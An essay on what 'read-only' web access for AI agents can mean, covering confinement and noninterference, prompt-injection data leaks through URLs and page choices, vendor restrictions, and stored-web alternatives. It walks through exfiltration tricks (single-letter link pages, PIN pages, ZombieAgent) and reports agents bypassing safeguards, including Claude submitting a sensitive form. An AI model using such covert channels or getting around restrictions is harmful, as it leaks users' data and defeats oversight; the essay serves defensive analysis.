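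A sealed tool is always change-free, because if the agent changed a site, something outside would depend on the agent. The two weaker meanings, change-free and retrieval-only, don't always go together. Many sites use POST for their search boxes, so a tool that submits those searches might change nothing and still not be retrieval-only.

### Confinement and noninterference

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone could use a program they didn't trust without it passing their data to its owner. Suppose a customer on a shared computer gives her income to a tax program that somebody else wrote. If the program gets the tax wrong, she has the wrong answer as evidence, but if it leaks her income, there will generally be no sign of it. Confining the program means running it so that it can't transmit anything to anyone but her.

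Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a program that writes the data into its owner's files. But the program could also hide a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can detect the slowdown.

In one of Lampson's examples, a confined tax program can leak data with only permission to read files. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. The tax program can therefore open a file to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0. The program's owner tries to write to the file and learns the bit from whether the system refuses. With two more files, one to signal that a bit is ready and one to signal that the owner has received it, the program can send any number of bits. Lampson's remedy was to have the confined program carry on reading a copy when someone tries to write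 to the file, so that the writer gets no indication that anyone was reading.

Lampson also wrote that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it too. A developer can't confine a stranger's web server and has no grounds for trusting every server on the web. By Lampson's rule, an agent that sends live requests to arbitrary sites isn't confined, even if every request is a GET.

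Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formalized this kind of requirement as noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains this as an experiment in which we delete the first group's actions from the history of a system and rerun the rest from the same starting point. If anyone in the second group could notice a difference, the first group has interfered.

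For an agent, the condition is that for every possible sequence of actions *w*,

view(*w*) = view(*P*(*w*))

where *P*(*w*) is the same sequence without the agent's actions, and "view" is what an outsider sees at the end. Suppose an agent opens a museum's page of opening hours on Monday, and the museum's web manager reads the server log on Tuesday. Without the agent's visit, the log would be a line shorter, so the agent has interfered. If it had read a copy saved the week before, the log would be the same either way.

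This experiment tests what the agent chooses. To test whether an agent reveals its private data, researchers compare two runs that differ only in that data and ask whether an outsider could tell them apart. The two tests can give different results. If an agent picks its pages before it has any private data, its visits still appear in the sites' logs but reveal nothing about that data.

Rushby criticised earlier definitions of security for describing a mechanism. These definitions gave no guidance when the mechanism proved inadequate, and people could follow them exactly and still build something obviously insecure. "The tool sends only GET requests" also describes a mechanism. Noninterference specifies the result a developer wants without prescribing how to achieve it.

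Researchers have begun to prove noninterference for AI agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as whether it is secret or comes from an untrusted source. The paper proves that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, though a program can still leak information through whether it finishes.

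They also point out that such a guarantee covers only what the labels track. CaMeL, an existing defence against prompt injection, runs inside an ordinary retry loop that it doesn't track. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and a program that keeps retrying can extract the whole secret. The labels also don't cover a live web server, which an agent may contact hundreds of times.

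### Why an operator cannot certify a live request

The case against calling live access read-only can be put as a short argument about the operator, meaning whoever runs the web tool:

1. A live request depends on the agent's choice.
2. Someone outside receives the request and may act on it.
3. The operator cannot know in advance what every recipient will do.
4. Therefore, the operator cannot certify that the request will have no side effects.

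How much of this an operator has to consider depends on what "read-only" means. An operator can certify that a tool is retrieval-only regardless of what recipients do. The first two steps are enough to show that a tool isn't sealed, because the recipient has already seen something that depends on the agent. The operator has to predict what recipients will do only when certifying that a tool is change-free.

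A developer can sometimes prevent the agent from choosing which pages to fetch. If a user pastes in a link and ordinary software always fetches the page before the model runs, nothing the model does can affect that request. But most research involves pages that the user hasn't already found, and when the agent picks those pages, it again controls which requests are sent. Even the fetch tool that Willison described, which could not open URLs Claude had composed, leaked a user's name through Claude's choice of links.

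Most servers that receive an agent's request do nothing beyond answering it, so an agent that looks up train fares is little cause for alarm. However, a low average rate of harm is only an estimate, and the operator was supposed to guarantee that requests have no side effects. The average is also a poor guide to the risk when an agent is under attack, because a prompt injection can send the agent to the rare server where its request will have a side effect.

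Vetting known sites is a better answer. An operator could limit the tool to 20 statistics offices and ask each one to confirm that its server changes nothing when it receives a GET. The operator might then have good grounds to claim that the tool changes nothing, at least if routine logs don't count. But a site's software can change the next day, and its developers may not know that their forms also accept GETs. Approving a site also means approving everything it hosts, which is how Superhuman's email assistant came to leak mail through a Google Form. A tool limited to statistics offices also can't help someone compare train fares.

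The objection to the sealed standard is that even a library visitor fails it. She walks past the librarian, takes a book someone else may want, and leaves it slightly more worn, yet nobody would say she had done anything but read. Experts have made similar complaints about confinement. Lampson called total isolation "quite impractical" and suggested limiting how much a program could leak as a less demanding alternative. In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that closing the least direct channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

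An agent can sometimes stay useful under a strict standard. On a set of simulated banking tasks, an agent that Garby and colleagues built did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Turning on CaMeL's checks halved CaMeL's usefulness. Strict rules would probably reduce an agent's usefulness more if it had to explore the web than they did on these banking tasks.

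The library objection shows that it would be unreasonable to forbid every agent that isn't sealed, but not that the operator can certify that an agent's access has no side effects. A library admits people without a guarantee that they will leave no trace, and a librarian supervises them. A developer can likewise decide that live access is worth the risk, but then has to supervise it as something that has effects. Unlike a library visitor, an agent may also act alongside many others and obey instructions that strangers have left in the pages it reads.

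### Effects that somebody can steer

A developer might try to justify calling a tool read-only by counting only the effects that an agent or attacker can control. A log entry would then count as harmless unless someone could use it to send a message or cause a particular result.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) develops a version of this idea for leaks. Dongol argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for a useful agent, because such an agent may be designed to disclose its user's data. For example, a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would violate it. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Dongol considers the real agent secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't.

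Suppose a stranger emails the assistant "send your calendar" and it obeys. The assistant passes Dongol's test, because the stranger could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If another email persuades the assistant to also send a private reset code, it fails, because no genuine meeting request would have produced the code.

Dongol proves that an agent satisfies relative security if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. On the web, the agent would have to stop sending requests after opening one page, which would end most research tasks. Relative security doesn't measure that loss. Dongol notes that an agent whose every request is blocked satisfies it trivially, so developers have to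 check separately whether the agent can still do its work.

The reply works fairly well against attackers who want private data. It lets a developer ignore disclosures that are part of the job and focus on what an injection adds. It does much less for ordinary browsing. Dongol excludes tools whose response depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, and agents whose model chooses every call. Many browsing agents choose every page they open, and an attacker's server can tailor its response to the request.

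A read-only tool can also cause harm by accident. Google's crawler deleted QuimaxW's recordings even though nobody had steered it towards them. Even a tiny effect can be steerable, since an agent can send a message by choosing which page's public visit count to raise. A developer could use steerability to decide which leaks to close first, but a tool with no steerable effects might still delete somebody's files.

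### A counter, a link and two stored copies

Four cases near the boundary separate the three meanings:

| Case | Retrieval-only | Change-free | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's visit raises a hit counter | Yes | No, strictly | No |
| The agent opens a link that expires once opened | Yes | No | No |
| The agent reads a page copied last week on a fixed schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's request makes a store of pages refresh its copy | Yes | Depends on the site | No |

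The hit counter is part of the site's data, so a tool that raises it is not change-free. An operator could reasonably exempt logs and counters, but should state the exemption, because some counters determine what an advertiser pays. The exemption would not affect whether the tool is sealed.

Some links can't be read without changing what is on the server. If a colleague shares a password through a service that deletes each message after its first viewing, an agent that opens the link deletes the message, even though it used a proper GET request.

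An agent that reads a copy of a page saved last week doesn't change the original site. The copying program may have raised a counter and added a line to a log there, but it would have done so even if the agent had never run. This holds only if the copying schedule is fixed. If the store copies popular pages more often, or adds any page an agent couldn't find to next week's list, the agent's choices affect the sites after a delay. The first leak on Lampson's list is a program that keeps what it learns and hands it over later. The operator also has to trust whoever runs the store, since they can see what the agent reads.

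If the store refreshes an out-of-date page when an agent asks for it, the agent's choice of page triggers a live request, even though the agent contacts only the store, just as it does when copies are refreshed on a schedule. An attacker with a set of out-of-date pages could read a message from which ones the store refreshes. Refreshing all of them every night, whatever the agent asks for, would prevent this.

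### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a practical guideline for developers who can't yet rely on a model to recognise prompt injection. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent should have no more than two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval.

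Grouping changes and communication under C fits noninterference, because both have effects that an outsider can see. They are also hard to separate in practice. A request that sends a password to an attacker's server usually adds a line to that server's log, and an edit to a public wiki is a message to anyone who reads it.

A "read-only" tool with live access to the open web exposes an agent to untrusted input (A) and lets it communicate externally (C). These are also two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. The developer then has to either keep private data and sensitive systems away from the agent or supervise it.

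Meta gives an example of each approach. A research assistant may send requests to arbitrary URLs, but it runs in a restricted browser with no existing logins and little private information beyond the user's prompt. A travel assistant has the user's details, so a person must confirm each booking, and the assistant may open only URLs from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. Limiting the URLs reduces what the travel assistant can send, but it can still convey one bit of information by choosing between two existing pages.

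Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. The agent could research a subject on the open web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before gaining access to internal systems. The pages might still contain a prompt injection, but by the time the agent has any private data, it can no longer send that data out.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could still write and communicate, but not with systems that matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

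Ayzenberg's answer addresses the danger to the user, but other people own most of the web. A developer could easily have classed the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal with Meta's research assistant, as having A and C but not B, because it acquired B only by breaking in.

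## Restricting live requests

Meta's rule covers what an agent may combine in one session, but a developer who wants live web access must also decide which requests to allow. Existing products filter requests by method, destination, exact URL or where the URL came from, and some ask the user. None of these checks can make a tool sealed, because any request that gets through still reveals something about the agent to a server. The checks differ a lot in what else they prevent.

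### Filtering by method

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a setting that fits the retrieval-only meaning almost exactly. In the cloud version, the agent has no internet access unless the user turns it on. The user can then limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests (OPTIONS is used to find out which kinds of request a server accepts). OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the filter blocks all other methods, including POST and DELETE. A Chinese version of the same page from September 2026, *智能体互联网访问*, still describes the setting.

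To apply such a rule, the filter has to read the request's method, but the encryption that hides a URL's path from an internet provider normally hides the method too. The version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer therefore decrypts the traffic and checks it before passing it on. It blocks any connection it can't decrypt.

This mode is named "limited" in the local version, and *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it as "read-only network access". Vaughan explains that it also turns off SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying traffic of any kind, because the filter can't determine whether the relayed traffic only reads data. A careful filter also has to check for WebSockets, the two-way connections that chat applications use, because each one opens with a GET request and then allows either side to send any data.

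In an example attack from OpenAI's documentation, a bug report contains a hidden instruction, and Codex follows it by running a command that sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server. The filter would block this command because it uses POST. But the message would easily fit in a URL, and the filter would allow a GET request containing the same text.

The filter stops most ordinary ways of changing a site. In the sample that Compagna and colleagues studied, about 87% of the state-changing requests used a method other than GET. The filter can't stop changes made with GET, such as when a `delete=yes` link deleted QuimaxW's recordings, and it would not have stopped the wiki edits of 2026 if the agents made them through URLs.

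The filter also blocks some harmless reading. Git, the program that most developers use to manage versions of their code, normally downloads a project over the web with a POST request. An agent behind the filter therefore can't download a public project in the usual way, even though downloading it doesn't change the project. Codex reduces the inconvenience by running its setup scripts with full internet access before the agent starts.

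### Filtering by destination

An allowlist limits where requests can go. Codex users can write their own, allow every site, or start from a preset called "Common dependencies", which covers sites that programmers download software from. GitHub puts Copilot's cloud agent behind a similar firewall by default, because malicious instructions or surprising behaviour could otherwise cause it to leak a customer's code.

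On its own, an allowlist doesn't satisfy any of the three meanings of read-only. The agent can still send POST requests to an approved site, and the site's owner can see what the agent requests. An allowlist mainly helps by keeping the agent away from servers that an attacker owns, so the attacker has to find a way to receive data through someone else's server.

Finding an allowed site that can leak data may not be hard. The Codex preset allowlist has 71 entries, and Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, warned at its launch in June 2025 that any of them might offer a way to leak data. One is `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and publish material. Willison thought OpenAI was wise to recommend the method filter as well, and it complements the allowlist because commenting on GitHub normally takes a POST. However, some software registries publish download counts for each package,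 so a GET can leave a trace that a stranger can read.

How much an entry covers depends on the tool. In the local version of Codex, `example.com` matches only that exact name, and the user has to write a pattern to include anything else. In Anthropic's fetch tool for developers, a domain covers all its subdomains, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. Allowing `google.com` there also allows `docs.google.com`, through which Superhuman's assistant leaked its users' mail.

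OpenAI points out that if a filter checks only the first address, an attacker can use a redirect on a trusted site to send the request to their own server. Checking every address along the way fixes this, but it doesn't help when the trusted site makes the second request itself, as some sites do when they fetch an image to display. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes leaks in which an approved service fetched the attacker's address, so the user's own software never had to contact the attacker.

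A filter that checks domain names can also let through requests to the wrong destination. Anthropic warns that a domain containing the Cyrillic letter "а" can look identical to one containing the Latin "a", so a developer might approve the wrong site without noticing. A domain's owner also decides which machine the name leads to, and can change it between the filter's check and the connection. Attackers use this technique, DNS rebinding, to reach machines on a private network. Codex looks up each name first and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges that this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

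An allowlist hinders some jobs much more than others. A programming agent may need only a few dozen sites, though OpenAI says that finding the right ones can take trial and error. A research agent often learns which sites it needs only as it reads, so a strict list would either stop its work or lead to frequent requests for exceptions.

### Checking the exact URL

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check for ChatGPT that asks whether an exact URL is already public, not whether the site is trustworthy. It works as follows:

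1. A crawler explores the public web and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to load a URL automatically, perhaps to open an article or display an image, the software looks for that URL in the crawler's records.
3. If the URL is there, the software loads it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still choose to open it.

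The check relies on the crawler having no access to the user's conversation with the agent. Suppose a malicious page causes the agent to add the user's home address to the end of a URL. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded a URL containing that address, so the request fails at step 2. The software doesn't have to detect that the URL contains a home address or classify the address as private.

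OpenAI designed the check to prevent leaks, but it should also prevent some state changes. Links that confirm an account, reset a password or cancel a subscription usually arrive by email, so a public crawler shouldn't have them. The crawler is also unlikely to have recorded a URL containing an SQL injection that an agent has just composed. A public link that deletes a page would pass the check, although the page may already be gone if the crawler visited the link. Public links that act on the visitor's own account, such as "log out", also pass.

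An agent limited to known pages can still send a message by choosing which one to visit. An attacker could publish a page for each of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs and wait for the crawler to record them all. The agent could then reveal the user's PIN to the attacker by visiting the matching page.

Embrace The Red also describes a less strict alternative to Rehberger's proposed ban on repeat visits. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and serve that copy if the agent requests the page again. This seems better because the agent can reread a page while the site receives only one visit.

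A limit on repeat visits caps how much information a fixed set of pages can convey. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, the attacker learns at most 36 bits from which pages the agent opened. If the order of the visits is also preserved, the maximum rises to about 140 bits, because the same pages can be opened in many different orders. Without the limit, the agent could keep spelling out data for as long as the session lasted. The attacker can raise the cap by adding pages, and the limit doesn't prevent the agent from leaking the PIN, which takes only one visit.

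OpenAI arrived at this design after several weaker ones. Rehberger reported the underlying leak in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first check that December, but he found ways around it. At one point, the Mac and iPhone apps didn't have the check. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes a later failure, in which the ZombieAgent attack used a separate ready-made address for each letter and digit. The article reports that OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT could open, and that one way for a link to qualify was to appear in a well-known public index.

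Rehberger considers the current check a significant improvement, but he still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about it and may build a feature that loads URLs without it.

There is little public evidence on how well the check works. OpenAI published a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, alongside its announcement, but the announcement itself gives no figures for how many leaks the check stops or how many ordinary links it rejects. *The Framing Gap* (2026) offers an indirect measure. In its tests of hidden instructions to send out a secret, a model used through an API leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials.

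That is encouraging, but the study was done without access to ChatGPT's internal workings and doesn't attribute the difference to any particular defence. The number of trials is also small. If ChatGPT leaked 6% of the time, 48 trials would still produce no leaks about one time in 20.

The check is least convenient for pages that a site generates on request. When someone searches for a train from Leeds to York on a particular morning, the URL of the results page often contains both stations and the date, a combination the crawler has probably never seen. The agent must then find the fare another way, or the user must face a warning about an ordinary link.

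### Checking where a URL came from

Anthropic's fetch tool instead checks whether the URL has already appeared in the conversation. It accepts URLs from the user's messages, search results and the results of tools that the developer has connected. It refuses URLs that Claude composed or that came from a program Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. The restriction on program output is presumably there because Claude could otherwise write a program that prints a URL it had made up.

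Willison, in *Claude API*, considers the ban on composed URLs the most protective part of the rule, because the usual attack tells a model to gather private data and attach it to a URL. He is less happy with the sources the rule accepts. Developers often paste an email or a document into what the software treats as the user's message, so a stranger's link can be accepted as if the user had typed it. The results of a developer's own tools may also contain strangers' links.

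This makes the rule weaker against some accidental changes than OpenAI's check. Suppose a developer connects Claude to a mailbox, and a message contains a link that confirms a new account. The link has appeared in a tool's results, so the fetch tool is allowed to open it. OpenAI's check would probably block the request, because no crawler has seen the link. If the user types a link into the chat, Anthropic's tool will open it whether or not a crawler has found it. ChatGPT will do the same, as Rehberger understands it at Embrace The Red.

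Until July 2026, the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited this gap with his site of single-letter links. Willison's *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026) adds that the site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the address would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it already knew of the problem. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* says the fix, which stops the agent from following links on external pages, prevents the attack "for now".

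The fix makes research harder. If Claude reads a news story that links to a court judgment, it can no longer follow the link with this tool. It has to find the judgment through a search or ask the user for the address. Claude can still choose which search results to open, so an attacker whose pages appear among them can still learn something from its choices.

Anthropic lets developers narrow this further by supplying an allowlist or limiting the number of fetches per request, which is unlimited by default. An agent that may open five pages, choosing from 64 each time, can convey at most 30 bits through its choices, which is more than enough for a PIN but too few for a random 16-digit number. Anthropic still advises developers to use the tool only in trusted settings or with data that isn't sensitive.

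A plain fetch tool stays retrieval-only under both this rule and OpenAI's check, because the model can only use it to request pages.

### Separating sites to read from sites to act on

Some tasks require both reading and acting. A user might want an agent to read the ingredients on a recipe site and add them to an online supermarket basket. The agent has no reason to click anything on the recipe site or to open the user's bank website.

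Google designed its agent for the Chrome browser around this distinction. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each task, where an origin is roughly a single site. The agent may only read from origins in the read-only set, but it may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. Data from a readable site should then be able to reach only writable sites. If a page includes a panel from an unrelated site, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that panel to the model.

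A gating function decides which sites belong in each set. Google doesn't expose it to web page content, so an instruction hidden in a recipe can't reach it directly. When the agent wants to go to a new site, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. The critic also reviews each of the agent's actions, but it receives only a description of the action, not the page that prompted it.

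This amounts to an allowlist that software creates for each task. It suits the open web much better than a fixed list, but it depends on a model's judgement of which sites are relevant. Relevant sites can also be dangerous. For example, the supermarket's site has to be in the writable set, but an attacker could hide an instruction in a product review there, telling the agent to do something that looks like ordinary shopping.

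Google's "read-only" sites aren't read-only in the stricter senses either. The agent still sends each one a live request, often from a browser where the user is logged in, and a GET request can act on an account without any clicking or typing. The request can also carry data to a site that the agent is only supposed to read from. Google evidently saw this problem, because Chrome also restricts URLs written by the model to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

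Google's first version was simpler than the design. It tracked only the writable set, which limited where the agent could act, and kept no separate list of what it could read. Parker explains that it is hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect people's tasks. Google Cloud later again described the agent as confined to sites strictly relevant to the task.

### Asking the user

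When the software can't decide, most of these designs ask the user. Chrome's agent asks before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a saved password. It is also designed to pause before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential step. Codex asks before running a command that needs network access, unless the user has changed the settings.

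The software has to know when to ask for approval. Chrome uses a fixed list of sensitive sites, which is predictable but can't include every clinic. Codex always asks before a connected tool takes an action that the tool's description labels destructive, even if the description also labels it read-only. That is a sensible way to handle conflicting labels, but it relies on the tool's maker to label the action correctly. If the maker forgets to mention that the tool deletes things, this rule won't catch it. Trusting every website to follow the convention that GET requests only retrieve data carries the same risk.

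A confirmation prompt is useful only if people read it, and evidence from older software on whether they do is mixed. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app. Those lists appeared with every installation, and most of the apps were harmless, so people had little reason to keep reading.

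Browser warnings did better in a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, which examined more than 25 million of them. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, and 70% of Chrome's. A warning's design and subject seem to strongly affect whether people heed it.

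Neither study involved AI agents, but the prompts agents show users are probably more like the Android lists. If one link in ten were missing from the crawler's records (a hypothetical figure), an agent reading 108 pages on retirement ages would produce about 11 warnings, nearly all for harmless links. OpenAI similarly says that frequent false alarms from strict allowlists can train people to click through without thinking.

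Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a request. A warning that shows the user's home address at the end of a URL is easy to understand, but a link ending in `/k` looks harmless even though it may be sending the third letter of a name. The user also can't tell from a URL whether opening the page will make the site delete something. And users can agree only to risks to their own data and accounts, so their approval doesn't cover a small archive whose server the agent is about to overload, and nobody asks the archive.

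Codex can send approval prompts to a second AI model instead of the user. This reviewer checks for leaks, attempts to find passwords, and destructive actions. It can approve low-risk actions, requires clear authorization from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action is blocked. Repeated prompts don't wear down a model's attention as they might a person's, but the model can still misjudge a request. It also reviews only actions that already need approval, so it never checks a GET request that the settings allow without asking.

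### How the restrictions compare

| Restriction | Which meaning of read-only it meets | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method filter (Codex) | Retrieval-only | GETs that change data; private data in URLs | Blocks reading that uses POST |
| Allowlist (Codex, Copilot) | None alone; change-free only if every listed site is | Leaks through approved sites; redirects, if unchecked | Useless for sites nobody thought to list |
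| Exact-URL check (OpenAI) | Retrieval-only, for a plain fetch tool | Signals through the choice of public pages; public links that act | Stops or delays made-to-order pages |
| Ban on composed URLs (Anthropic) | Retrieval-only, for a plain fetch tool | Signals through the choice of results; one-time links in messages | The agent can't follow links from page to page |
| Separate sites for reading and acting (Chrome) | None, since the agent may act on some sites | GETs that act on an account; harmful actions that look relevant | Mistakes about which sites a task needs |
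| User confirmation | None | Anything the user approves or the software doesn't ask about | Interruptions, and prompts that people stop reading |

The restrictions fail on different requests, so a developer gains a good deal by combining them. A logged-out agent with a method filter and an exact-URL check couldn't order anything with a saved card, submit a form by POST or put a password in a new URL. Codex's cloud version also removes the passwords and keys a user has stored for a project before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them even if a request gets past the filters.

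Most of these restrictions, however, are applied to one request at a time, so requests that are each allowed can still add up to a heavy load on a server. A thousand agents could each open the same public table on a statistics office's site without breaking any rule about methods, destinations or URLs. To prevent that, the agents' operator has to count requests across all of them, because a per-agent limit would still let a thousand requests arrive at once.

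## Reading from stored copies instead of the live web

If those thousand agents read a stored copy of the table, the statistics office would receive no requests from them. With stored web access, an agent searches and reads copies of pages collected beforehand, and nothing it does contacts the sites. Done properly, stored access can make a web tool sealed, which no filter on live requests can do.

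### How a stored web works

Suppose an agent needs the retirement age in Slovakia. Some time earlier, a crawler requested each page on a list of addresses, saved it, and added any new links to the list. Other software then built an index of which pages contain which words. Many newer indexes also hold an embedding for each page, which is a list of numbers that a model calculates from the text so that pages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

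When the agent searches for "Slovakia pension age", the store's software compares the query with the index and returns titles and extracts. When the agent opens a result, the software returns the saved text. The crawler copied that text from the pension ministry's site on its own schedule, so the agent leaves no trace in the ministry's log, as noninterference requires.

The agent therefore can't change a site by opening a link. If it requests an address ending in `delete=yes`, it gets an old copy or an error. If a prompt injection makes the agent add a password to a URL, the request goes only to the store, which doesn't have that page. The agents in the wiki episode could have read the wiki this way, but they couldn't have left each other messages on it.

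The crawler's requests can still do damage, as Google's did to QuimaxW's recordings, and they use the sites' servers. A crawler probably fetches many pages that no agent will read. But it doesn't have any user's login or private data, and one visit can serve any number of agents. If a model in training makes 50 attempts at a question and opens the same ten pages each time, live browsing takes 500 requests, while the crawler needs to fetch only ten pages.

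A store can also make it harder for an agent to get around a site's refusal. Many site owners publish a `robots.txt` file that asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages. If the crawler obeys, those pages never enter the store, and the agent can't reach them by disguising their addresses because it has no access to the site's server.

### Keeping the store separate from the sites

An ordinary cache, such as the one in a web browser, contacts the site when it lacks a page. A store that did this would pass the agent's request on to the site, including any password in the URL. The store therefore has to return an error when a page is missing, without contacting the site.

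The operator also can't let agents' reading influence the crawler. If the crawler refreshed pages more often because agents read them often, an attacker could learn something from the timing of its visits, though the signal would be slow and unreliable.

Pages missing from the store can create a much bigger leak. If the operator gave the crawler the URLs that agents had requested but not found, the crawler would send each full URL to the site it points to, including whatever the agent had added to the end.

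Even a perfect store covers only the requests that go through it. Data can still leave if a chat program loads an image linked in the agent's answer, or if the agent can run code with a network connection.

### OpenAI's offline web search and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT's searches to pages OpenAI has already indexed or cached. OpenAI offers it to organizations with strict rules about data, including certain business, education, healthcare and government customers. If a page hasn't been stored, ChatGPT can't retrieve it, so the user has to supply the text, find another source or, if their organization allows it, switch to live search.

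It is less clear whether agents can influence when OpenAI refreshes its copies. OpenAI lists popularity among the factors that affect a page's schedule, and says that rarely accessed pages are more likely to be missing or out of date. It doesn't say how it measures popularity. If it counts how often ChatGPT opens a page, an agent that reads the page could bring the crawler back sooner, but if it counts links from other sites, the agent has no influence. OpenAI also says only that the setting should "reduce the chance" that queries reach a live outside search provider, depending on how the workspace is set up.

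Lockdown Mode is a broader setting, which some people with personal accounts can also use. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, OpenAI makes the firmer claim that browsing uses cached content "so no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". Software enforces the restriction whatever the model decides, so making a prompt injection more persuasive does not help an attacker get around it.

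OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what else the setting turns off or limits. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary replies, which closes the route through which Superhuman users' mail leaked. It can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Agent mode and Deep Research are off completely. OpenAI evidently concluded that replacing only the search tool would leave too many other ways for data to leak.

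Lockdown Mode leaves some routes through which data could leak. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, and a user with a personal account can switch it off for a single chat. Organizations can keep apps connected, and OpenAI warns that data could still leak through those apps, through unforeseen combinations of features, or through new techniques.

In its advice about apps, OpenAI tells administrators not to enable an action that writes data unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result, which comes close to noninterference. But it treats reading from a trusted app as a less likely way for data to leak, on the grounds that reading has no "write-side effects". This usual assumption about read-only access may well hold for a company's own document store, where no outsider sees the logs, but an administrator would have to check it for each app.

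### The announcements of October 2026

In October 2026, two of the largest AI developers announced limits on live web access in their own research. Anthropic was first. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

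Anthropic still cut back live access. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is restricting access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Its new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case in testing, which is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew about those cases.

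OpenAI's announcement about training, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, followed on 23 October. By then, OpenAI had already removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes the change as a response to a series of incidents. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the change was part of security work over several months, and that it had built an "offline world", a cached version of the web where models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Models were already using it by 20 September, nearly three weeks before Anthropic's report.

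According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, OpenAI disabled live internet access during training because it considered this the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the restriction will stay until OpenAI has stronger security. Complete isolation isn't feasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

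Stored pages suit training better than most other uses. Training doesn't need current information, such as today's train fare, so an old page works as long as the expected answer matches it. Every attempt also sees the same pages, which makes it easier to tell whether a model has improved or a site has changed. A model can also place many orders in a simulated shop without creating real ones that someone has to cancel.

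Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline, and isolating training infrastructure difficult and expensive, according to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur. The worry about simulation seems reasonable, because a model that has only seen saved pages may handle a live site badly when a form rejects its dates or the page changes halfway through a task. UNN, relaying TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well the offline approach works compared with letting models use the open internet.

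The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler raised a different objection. He told Fortune that cutting data centers off from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them, and that he wasn't sure the security benefit would justify such a "huge overhead" for one company acting alone. Giving models cached pages is a much less drastic measure, because researchers keep their own connections.

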